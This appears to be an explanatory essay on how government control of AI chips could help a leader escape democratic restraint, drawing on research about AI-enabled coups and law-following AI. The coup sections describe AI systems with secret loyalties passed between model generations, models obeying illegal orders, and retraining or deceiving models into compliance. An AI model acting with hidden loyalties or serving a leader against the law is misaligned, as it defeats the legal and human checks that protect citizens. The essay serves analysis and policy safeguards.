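# Government control of AI compute and the risk of executive entrenchment

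## Compute oversight and executive entrenchment

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and governments increasingly treat those chips as a way to govern AI. They subsidise chip production, restrict exports and sometimes require reports from the owners of large installations. Compute oversight is any public power to track, license, allocate or shut down AI compute. Its advocates are mostly concerned with safety. If a dangerous AI system takes tens of thousands of scarce chips to build, a state that controls the chips can intervene before the system is built.

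Much of a government's control over AI compute would fall to the executive, meaning the head of government and the departments, forces and agencies under them. Executive entrenchment occurs when an incumbent makes it impractical for elections, courts or the legislature to remove or restrain them. A president, prime minister or ruling party that controlled the chips might keep the best AI for itself, and so depend less on the people who can normally refuse an order or vote a government out.

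### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

An AI chip is a data-centre processor used mainly to train and run large AI models. Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to render images. A cluster is a network of many AI chips working on one task. A model learns from data during training and then performs tasks, such as answering a question, during inference. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but users request so many inferences that they account for most AI compute.

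*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues for governing AI through its hardware. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and various universities and other research institutes, and they disagreed considerably about which policies would be wise. They identify three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute) and find that compute has four properties the other two mostly lack.

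Large AI computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, like the kind Amazon's cloud division had recently announced, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site that size needs permits and a large power supply, and it is usually visible from above. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building is not enough to determine what its machines are doing.

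Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has a chip can disconnect it, and nobody else can use the chip while one user occupies it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, however, at almost no cost. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is also quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, so they can write numerical thresholds into rules, which they can't do for the talent of a research team. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and no longer in force, required American companies to notify the government of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

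The last property is a concentrated supply chain. In early 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, all of which were made by one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A government with influence over any of these firms can affect the supply of AI chips far beyond its own borders. It can do so without affecting ordinary computing, because data-centre AI chips are a tiny share of production. Sastry and colleagues estimate that they made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

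Control over compute does not give a government control over all AI. Each year, better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system for predicting protein shapes, took about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4, and one copy of a finished large model may run on a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues respond that the newest and most general systems will keep needing more compute, even as older capabilities require less. If they are right, compute oversight will most affect frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time) and the largest deployments. These are presumably also the systems that an ambitious government would most want for itself.

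The authors use the four properties to derive three capacities that a state could gain. One is visibility, the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. For example, they describe an international chip registry in which makers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip to a ledger, perhaps with a unique identifier in each chip, so that auditors could spot missing chips.

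Allocation is the ability to influence who builds which systems, and when. In one version, called a "compute reserve", public authorities would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then resell them or rent out access to them at whatever pace they thought safe. They could also refuse buyers they had not vetted.

Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to rule violations. A chip might carry a digital licence that the regulator renews periodically, and would slow down or stop if the licence lapsed. The authors call enforcement through hardware highly speculative, and as of 2024 no one had shown that it would withstand determined tampering. The registry needs much less new technology, although they leave open how to mark each chip cheaply.

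### How elected leaders escape restraint

Political scientists already have terms for executive entrenchment, most of which predate concern about AI. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) examined six ways state actors weaken or remove the institutions that sustain a democracy. In two of them, an elected leader overturns or dismantles the limits on the office.

A self-coup is an unlawful seizure of extra power by a leader who already holds office. In Bermeo's account, a freely elected chief executive suspends the constitution and takes power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. She counted five such coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

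Executive aggrandizement is slower. An elected executive weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, mostly through legal channels. Each change comes from a vote or a freely elected official's decree, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate throughout. Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan is one of her main cases. A 2010 referendum approved constitutional changes that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister new power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law allowed the national intelligence agency, whose head the president appoints, to collect data from any entity in Turkey without a judge's permission or later review.

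Rafael Correa of Ecuador reached a similar result by different means. 82 per cent of voters backed his call for a constitutional assembly. The assembly then sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. By December 2015 his party had enough seats to abolish presidential term limits.

Aggrandizement, though, is a process that may or may not end in entrenchment. Bermeo is fairly hopeful on this point, because opponents can win power back as long as some electoral competition survives. Correa, for example, announced in 2015, after protests and defeats in local elections, that he would not run again in 2017. She is more troubled by how hard the process is to recognise. Established democracies often change their laws on elections and communications, and a critic who alleges a bad motive usually cannot prove it. A law on AI chips would pose that problem acutely, since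 it could have a good safety purpose and still give the executive a power to use against its opponents.

In the most recent global count, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, lists 44 countries moving towards autocracy in 2025 and 18 moving towards democracy. The number moving towards autocracy was 12 in 2005 and reached a record 50 in 2021. V-Dem combines ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts into an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1, and counts a country as moving towards autocracy when small yearly falls add up to more than 0.1.

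The 44 countries include 16 that were autocracies before the decline began and have since grown harsher, so the figure is not a count of elected leaders who are undermining democracies. In Peru, the legislature is more responsible for the decline than the president. The total fell from 50 partly because Russia and Turkey, where stable autocratic regimes are already in place, no longer count as moving towards autocracy. Of the 28 countries that started out as democracies, 15 had ceased to be democracies by the end of 2025. Self-coups still occur. Nord and colleagues record one in Tunisia, and a failed attempt by South Korea's president to impose martial law in 2024.

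The United States, which has jurisdiction over most frontier AI compute, joined the list in this edition. V-Dem's score for the American legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a hundred years, while the scores for elections held steady. These scores are expert judgements about a single year, and V-Dem recalculates its past scores with every edition. Still, the weakening of the legislature bears most directly on compute, because a legislature would ordinarily limit how a president uses powers over compute.

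### What the advocates concede

Sastry and colleagues call compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could infringe civil liberties, prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes. Some of the dangers they list would arise even under a well-meaning government, such as regulatory capture, in which a powerful company turns the regulator to its own purposes. Critics of licensing make the related complaint that a costly licence would shut smaller competitors out of the market.

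The information that a regulator gathers about clusters and training runs is itself a risk. It includes commercial and strategic secrets that would attract spies, and an official who leaves for a rival firm takes some of that knowledge along. Sastry and colleagues also ask how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" might misuse a chip registry, but leave the question open. The Turkish intelligence law suggests part of an answer, since a similar law would let the president's appointee read the whole registry without a judge's approval.

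They warn more strongly about remote shut-off. Hackers could seize any mechanism that lets a regulator disable a chip remotely, and whoever lawfully controls it could abuse it. They would consider such a mechanism only where the expected harm from AI was extremely high. More generally, they say that concentrated power has historically been associated with the suppression of dissent, entrenched inequality and poor economic decisions.

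This last part of the discussion is only a few sentences long, and the works it cites are about concentrated power in other settings, not chips. It does not explain, step by step, how a head of government could use a registry or a licensing office to guarantee winning an election. The omission probably follows from how the authors framed their task. They define a "policymaker" as any authority, "ideally legitimate", that can change rules or behaviour, including legislators, security officials and even decision-makers at AI companies. That definition is reasonable for asking what compute could do for public safety, but less useful for asking what happens when the authority itself is the threat, or when one branch of government takes a power meant for another. The authors propose legal and procedural safeguards, but these work only if institutions are willing to apply them.

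States that leave AI chips alone give up oversight that may be needed to prevent the worst harms. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of AI cannot prevent those harms on their own, because copies of a model can run on few machines, thieves can steal it, and a single dangerous output, such as the design of a pathogen, can spread from one user to the whole world. A state that cannot see or stop a large training run may learn of the danger only afterwards. Power would also remain concentrated under a weak state. Outside China, three companies dominated the rental of computing power in 2024, and voters had no say over any of them.

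A state too weak to oversee compute cannot stop others from misusing it. But if a state can find a hidden cluster, refuse chips to a reckless developer and halt a runaway system, it could also use those powers against a newspaper, an opposition party or a company that had displeased the president, since the hardware works the same way in either case.

A state can be strong without one person commanding all its strength, so the dilemma is not absolute. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would start a very large job only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. This might spread power, but they point out that it would also give each signatory a veto over technical progress.

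Erdoğan and Correa entrenched themselves without controlling AI chips, using courts, media laws and electoral rules. Showing that a leader could abuse control of compute therefore shows little, since leaders can abuse almost any power. Special concern is justified only if compute would make entrenchment easier than these older methods do, or harder to undo.

The strength of that case depends on which of four powers is in question. A government can register chips and clusters, so that it knows who has them and where. It can license them, and so decide who may own them or train a frontier model on them. It can command, by ordering suppliers to fill its contracts first or by shutting machines down. Or it can own the chips, and then it no longer needs a private company's cooperation to run them.

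## How control of compute could become control of the state

A leader who wants to escape restraint usually needs many people's help. People have to draft the decrees, arrest opponents and keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The third official in line carried out the order, but the two refusals made it very hard to present the dismissal as routine.

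*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that rulers' dependence on other people limits their power, and that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to run departments and workers to produce wealth, so they have to keep at least some of these people on side. If AI systems could do all this work, a ruler would no longer have to persuade anyone. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force after a coup, and the ruler could eventually discard even the allies who had helped carry it out.

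The paper considers AI systems that would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion, public administration and cyber offence. It acknowledges that AI in early 2025 fell far short of this. Its argument is that leaders could use such systems to seize power, and it makes no claim about how many would want to.

### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. One is singular loyalty, in which developers openly build AI systems to obey one person or a small group. In one hypothetical example, a military buys robot soldiers amid rising tension with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they follow his orders as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out an illegal order.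 In a hypothetical civilian example, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential directives first and performs only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the president continue.

Neither story requires the leader to be planning a coup at the outset. Elected leaders are entitled to direct their departments, so it is hard to write a rule that separates proper obedience from dangerous obedience. It is even harder in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is.

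AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that uses them while working for someone else. An executive at an AI company could have one generation of systems insert a hidden loyalty into the next, until the government and the army were using copies with that loyalty. Davidson and colleagues consider company executives the most likely to do this. Senior officials would be in a similar position if the state controlled AI development so closely that they were in effect the project's executives. An attempt in 2025 would have been hard to hide because it would have required a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it.

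Exclusive access is the risk factor most directly tied to chips. It means that a few executives or officials have far stronger AI than anyone else. This could happen if rising costs left only one leading developer, or if the government merged the leading projects in the name of national security. Those executives or officials could then reserve the best systems for themselves on similar grounds. Exclusive access would also make the other dangers worse. A head of state could ask the AI how best to place loyal systems in the army, and auditors with weaker AI might fail to detect a hidden loyalty.

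Heads of state would have several routes to a coup, and most of them involve military AI. The simplest is to give orders to robot forces that obey, and another is to hack those forces. In one scenario, the president and a few officials keep the most advanced cyber capabilities to themselves. When the legislature opposes him, the president breaks into the military's AI systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. A leader might also abuse procurement to build a personal guard of autonomous weapons. None of these plans requires control of the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

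The remaining route needs no military AI and looks much more like the executive aggrandizement Bermeo described. A head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new government agency, citing national security, and gains personal access to a huge AI workforce skilled in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslides, and he uses the AI to watch the population and choose which opponents to take to court. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature, meeting little resistance.

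This scenario matters most here because it begins with a decision about who controls AI development. It also assumes a great deal about elections. The landslide victories depend on how much better AI would be than people at campaigning and strategy, and Davidson and colleagues concede in an appendix that this is unclear.

### Four conditions

For control of compute to lead to entrenchment in this way, four things have to be true. AI must be able to replace the people whose cooperation the leader needs. The leader must have access to AI that the other branches of government and the opposition lack. The systems must obey even illegal orders from the leader. And the leader must have enough time to act before others respond.

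Replacing state personnel with AI depends partly on research advances that no government can simply order. If a system cannot run a tax office, running ten million copies of it will not change that. But once a capable system exists, the number of chips determines how many copies can work at once. This applies most clearly to work done at a computer. Police officers and soldiers also do physical work, and Davidson and colleagues accept that robots able to match people at every physical task would require significant technical progress.

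Control of compute most directly affects access, because whoever controls the chips can keep others from using them. If a government used licences or ownership to keep the best systems to itself, a court or an opposition party would face an executive with far better legal and strategic advice than its own. Making those systems available to everyone would only partly solve the problem. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few people could still have a dangerous advantage if they alone had enough inference compute to get the best results. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, put some limit on a government's ability to keep AI to itself.

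Controlling compute does not by itself make AI models obedient. A chip runs whatever model its operator loads, and the model's training largely determines how it responds to an unlawful order. A president who seized every data centre in the country might therefore find that the models there refused to help. But control of compute can help a government obtain obedient models indirectly. Someone with the chips, the model's parameters and some skilled staff can retrain the model, and Davidson and colleagues warn that any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could produce one that violates its original rules. A government that allocated compute could also withhold it from developers whose models refused unlawful orders and favour those whose models complied.

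Control of compute could help a leader act faster than courts and legislatures can respond. According to *AI-Enabled Coups*, a system that thought ten times as fast as a person and worked around the clock would do thirty days' thinking in one. A leader with many such systems could prepare a new decree before a court had finished reading the last one. But elections usually have fixed dates, and a government that first had to seize or build large clusters would give others warning. Davidson and colleagues make a much stronger claim about military research. They think AI from a single project could contribute more intellectual labour in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A leader might then have new weapons before the legislature knew they existed. This seems to be the step in the argument furthest from anything yet observed.

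### How many workers a cluster could run

A rough calculation shows how chips translate into labour. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. If a worker is one copy of a model producing text continuously, then:

AI workers = (chips × tokens per second per chip) ÷ tokens per second per worker

Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s. Davidson and colleagues, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, put an H100's speed at 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and assume that operators get 40 per cent of that in practice. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each one, so one chip can process 4,000 tokens per second.

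The same report puts a worker's pace at 117 tokens per second, the speed at which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in January 2025. The cluster could then run 20,000 × 4,000 ÷ 117, or about 680,000 workers. This estimate is generous, because a chip that writes one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of the throughput, the cluster would run about 68,000 workers. But these workers run all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so the two totals correspond to the working hours of 3.3 million and 330,000 people.

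These figures measure only how much text the models could produce. No number of copies of GPT-4o could have run a ministry, and a system that could might need a larger model, or several copies to check each other's work. Instead of counting tokens, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI will become as efficient as the human brain, which by various estimates performs between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. On that basis, the same cluster could run between 160 and 1.6 million AI workers. For the largest AI company in 2030, with the equivalent of 100 million H100s, they estimate between 1 million and 10 billion, and think the top of the range is more plausible.

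The estimates vary too widely to be of much use as a forecast, but in all of them, doubling the number of chips doubles the number of AI workers. A government that controlled the chip supply could therefore decide how many AI workers it had and limit how many everyone else had.

### A president who can supervise everyone

A leader might not need to replace officials if AI could make them easier to control. Rozenshtein (2025) makes this argument about the American presidency in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. The theory of the unitary executive holds that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view. But Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, says that in practice one person could never supervise nearly 3 million employees across 400 agencies,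 whatever the constitution allowed.

Rozenshtein thinks AI could let a president control even routine agency decisions. Developers could train a model, which he calls "TrumpGPT", on a president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts to predict what the president would want. Agencies would run every memo and recommendation through the model to check that it matched the president's priorities. The president could thus have an "opinion" on a wetlands permit or an organic food label without ever having heard of it, and would only need to review a sample of decisions now and then to keep the model accurate.

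The lecture also describes four ways AI could expand presidential power. Constant AI-enabled attacks could justify permanent emergency powers. Automated detection could allow the government to punish every violation of the law, including minor ones that Congress expected prosecutors to ignore. Machine-written messages could overwhelm public debate, and secret military systems could act too fast for Congress to oversee. Control over the bureaucracy would make each of these more dangerous, because a president could use the new powers through every agency at once.

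Rozenshtein argues that none of this needs AI much better than today's, and he gives one real example. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. DOGE later asked employees to list what they had accomplished that week, and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same method could detect dissent or disloyalty. That seems technically right, but he offers no evidence that DOGE did this. The rest of his case is legal analysis and imagined scenarios, and he describes the lecture as a first draft of research with a colleague.

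If his argument is right, limiting the government's control of compute may not prevent such abuse, because monitoring employees takes few chips. Suppose that each of the 3 million employees writes 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words. At the rates assumed above, a model could read all of it on fewer than 100 chips, or fewer than 900 at the lower throughput. The model need not be the newest, and Meta could not stop DOGE from using Llama because it had published the model's parameters. A president could therefore monitor the bureaucracy without controlling a frontier cluster. Replacing the bureaucracy would take far more chips, since on the generous assumptions, matching the hours of the whole federal workforce would take most of a 20,000-chip cluster.

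Officials under surveillance can still refuse, but refusal becomes riskier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, which Rozenshtein co-wrote in 2026, treats officials' partial independence as a basic feature of modern government that exists because human beings carry out the president's orders. American agencies are already adopting AI quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* counts 3,611 uses in the government's April 2026 inventory, about half of them deployed or in pilot. The count alone does not show how many of these systems make decisions officials used to make.

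### Repression with ordinary software

The systems that governments already use are a better guide to the near future than scenarios about robot armies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six of them: Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck welfare fraud detector, Israel's Lavender targeting system in Gaza, a policing platform in Xinjiang, and the Moscow metro's Sfera facial recognition network. The paper uses audits, procurement notices, leaked material, journalism and official statements to trace each system through ten stages, from the original idea and procurement to testing, oversight and current use. It examines each stage for features that contributed to six authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability or repressing people before they act.

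They found similar features in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the two to differ a great deal. Several systems drew on records the state had collected for other purposes. Moscow presented Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares, yet by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents for taking part in protests. Formal safeguards often did little in practice. Police who searched Flock's database had to record a reason, but many entries were too vague to audit. The Israeli military stated that analysts verified Lavender's targets, but journalists reported that the analysts spent about twenty seconds on each, just long enough to check that the target was male.

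The Lavender reports complicate the argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*, because people could still refuse and apparently seldom did. Human staff are a weaker check than the Watergate story suggests, at least when they are under pressure to approve the machine's output quickly. Amsterdam is a counterexample, because the city shut down SlimmeCheck after a series of bias audits. Tests found that the system was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens.

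Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can support authoritarian practices without being highly capable. In Xinjiang, advanced computer vision fed the platform, but simple rules determined whom the authorities detained. The researchers chose six systems that already fitted a framework for AI-enabled authoritarianism, so finding authoritarian features in all six does not show how common such abuse is. They also left the study of features that might have prevented harm for later work, and had to rely on public information in English about systems that are often secret. None of the six cases shows a leader using AI to escape an election, but they do show that repression doesn't require a frontier model or control over the chips that train one.

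### Could the developers or the models refuse?

A government that controlled every large cluster would still depend, at first, on the people who build and maintain the models. Engineers could resign, warn the public or decline to train an obedient version. To preserve this check, Davidson and colleagues recommend that employees keep their influence over AI development even once machines can do their jobs. They worry that AI will take over AI research, after which an executive or official could order changes that no human engineer would see. Even before then, staff who refused to cooperate could more easily deny a leader the next model than the current one, which would keep running after they resigned.

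In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, during a wider argument over how the law should constrain the executive's use of AI. On 26 March a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute (O'Keefe 2026, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*). A developer can therefore resist the executive, but it may need a court to protect it, and a preliminary injunction is temporary.

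The models might also refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve their users only within the law. It defines agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It calls an agent that obeys its user regardless of the law an "AI henchman", and warns that a government staffed by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. The paper compares its proposal to the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee has no duty to follow an unlawful instruction.

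O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current AI models can read statutes and judgments directly, with some reliability, so programmers don't have to translate each law into computer code. Legal scholars used to assume this translation was necessary, though it is hopeless for a phrase like "due process". O'Keefe and colleagues prefer building compliance into AI systems to threatening punishment, which works badly against governments because officials often have immunity from lawsuits. Built-in compliance, like a speed bump, works even when no police officer is watching. Crimes that depend on intent are harder to handle, since it is unclear what a machine intends. They suggest inferring intent from the machine's instructions, training and written reasoning, or checking only whether it performed the forbidden act.

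If this worked, it would remove obedience, the one condition for control of the state that control of compute does not supply. But a law-following system might well help an executive expand its power within the law. For example, it could have helped carry out Turkey's 2014 law on judges. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about legal actions that would help a coup.

A leader could also get around a model that did object. AI systems usually have less information about their circumstances than a human official would, so someone could deceive them with a false account of events. Training the model to defer to an official interpreter of the law would leave a similar risk, because the interpreter could then use the model to take power.

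AI agents therefore have to keep following the law even under pressure from the people this is meant to restrain. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents will not follow the law by default, and Rozenshtein, who includes the idea among his possible remedies, says that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for verification before agents receive government power, including tests of whether they obey the law when told not to. Such tests would be worth little if the executive ran them on its own agents. This is one reason to want outside auditors and a legislature with access to the models, both among the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose.

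### Capabilities that nobody has demonstrated

The full version of the argument depends on AI that nobody has demonstrated, such as systems that could replace an army or win a landslide for a candidate. All three of the risk factors in *AI-Enabled Coups* assume capabilities far beyond those of early 2025. The paper cites company leaders who expected human-level AI within years, but also a 2023 survey of researchers whose median dates ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how human-level AI was defined.

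Davidson and colleagues reply that progress has been rapid, that the relevant capabilities could arrive together, and that safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Their argument is a good reason to prepare, because rules on presidential power are much easier to pass before a president has an AI workforce than after, but it is not evidence that the workforce is coming.

Rozenshtein and Sania and colleagues argue instead that leaders can do serious damage with AI that already exists. They are probably right, but the damage they describe does not depend on who controls frontier compute. A few hundred chips are enough to read the civil service's email, and the Moscow metro identified protesters without a frontier model. Control of the largest clusters would matter far more to a leader who wanted to do without the civil service altogether, but that part of the argument has the least evidence.

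## How complete a government monopoly on advanced AI could be

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) draws on public records of about 500 large AI computers. Governments and universities' share of the total performance of these systems fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in early 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80. The leading machine in 2019 was Summit, which the US Department of Energy ran for scientific research, with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips belonging to the AI company xAI.

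The 15 per cent figure probably overstates governments' share. The records cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The figure also combines every government and public university in the world, so any one executive presumably owns far less. An executive that wanted exclusive control of advanced AI would need to gain control of a great many chips that others own.

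### How far a government would have to go

A government seeking a monopoly on advanced AI would have to deal with only a few owners of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, equal to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which implies a world total of around 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. That leaves less than a quarter for everyone else, including all governments outside China.

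The companies that train frontier models often own very few chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, so an official with power over these cloud providers would also have power over the developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 30% of the world's stock. An executive who took over that much would control most current frontier development, although the former owners' competitors could try to assemble new clusters from the remaining chips.

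Buying an equal stock would be slow and conspicuous. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion, or about $35,000 a chip, and at that price 6.1 million chips would cost more than $200 billion. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but they are scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute. A government that wanted this much compute quickly would have to command or seize chips that already exist.

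The American government is in by far the best position to monopolize advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A president who controlled every chip on American soil would have 2.6 times as much compute as the rest of the world combined, and about seven times as much as China. A tenfold lead over all other countries combined would require 91 per cent of the world's compute. A Chinese leader who controlled every chip in China would have only about a tenth of the world's compute.

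### Training, running and using

"Exclusive AI" could mean that only the executive can train the next frontier model, or that only the executive can run a huge number of copies of a capable model. It could also mean that nobody else can use a capable model at all, so that a judge or an opposition party could not use even one copy to read a draft law.

Controlling chips is a good way to monopolise training, because training a frontier model takes a large cluster and a lot of time. Developing one also takes compute beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. A challenger would therefore need a large, detectable cluster for much longer than a single run.

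Controlling chips would also help a government monopolize the ability to run many copies of an advanced AI model. A thief who copied the model's parameters but had no computing cluster could not run enough copies to serve as a large workforce.

It is much harder to stop people from running a single copy of a model, because that takes so few chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If a government controlled 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, the remaining 200,000 H100-equivalents would be ten times the 20,000-chip cluster considered earlier, and on the same assumptions could run between 680,000 and 6.8 million copies of a model. The government could run 99 times as many copies, which might well be decisive in some contests, but its opponents would still have capable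 AI.

### How long a lead in compute lasts

A monopoly on training also wears away as algorithms improve. Suppose the leader has *k* times as much compute as a rival, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the leader's present level takes only 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> of the compute it takes today. The rival, with 1/*k* of the leader's compute, can reach that level once *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *k*, which gives:

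*t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

| Leader's advantage (*k*) | Years at *g* = 3 | Years at *g* = 6 | Years at *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (all US chips against the rest of the world) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

A hundredfold lead in compute lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one. An executive trying to protect one particular capability therefore gains less time than might be expected from each further increase in its share of the world's chips.

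Much more depends on *g*, which nobody knows well. The low value comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts that study with a newer analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which puts *g* between 16 and 60. The newer analysis includes improvements made after the main stage of training, which the older one mostly left out. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites the same range of 3 to 60.

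Six is a middle value, consistent with Epoch AI's summary that the compute required falls "several times" a year, possibly by ten times or more. Epoch also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that better training data may account for much of the gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measures how much models improved each year at a fixed training budget. Its estimates run from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale, so they do little to narrow the range.

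Two models in Epoch AI's published data provide a rough check on the formula. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one capability index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on it and took an estimated 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148.2 and took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The scores' margins of error overlap, yet Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute. For that difference in compute, the formula predicts a wait of 2.2 years at *g* = 3 and about seven months at *g* = 60.

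A comparison of one pair could easily mislead. Epoch marks the training figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which passes on some of the leader's progress without any new algorithm. Still, an executive who counted on a tenfold lead for two years of protection would be taking a considerable risk.

The formula also wrongly treats *g* as the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that for training runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, against the usual estimate of 22,000 for large models. That is a good reason to doubt that frontier training will soon fit on a home computer. But it doesn't show that serious rivals would be held back, since one H100 can perform 10<sup>16</sup> operations in seconds. The paper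 also traces 72 per cent of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change of model design, so progress probably comes in jumps, and a lead could last much longer than the formula predicts or end early.

Rivals may also acquire more chips. If a rival's compute grows by a factor of *h* each year, the wait shortens to ln *k* ÷ ln(*gh*). Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year. A rival growing at that pace from a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with the leader's present level in 1.1 years at *g* = 3, instead of 2.1. A government that controls the supply of new chips can stop this growth. Control over future production may therefore matter as much as the chips already in its data centres, at least if algorithms improve slowly, but such control hardly matters at *g* = 60.

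All these times refer to a fixed level of capability, but by the time the rival reaches the leader's old level, the leader has reached a higher one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect", where more people can afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", where everyone gets more from the compute they have.

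How much a lead in AI helps an executive depends on the task. An opposition party using last year's best legal AI could probably still write a competent court challenge. Cyber defence depends more on how the two sides' AI compares, so defenders whose AI is a year behind the attackers' might keep losing.

### Open-weight models

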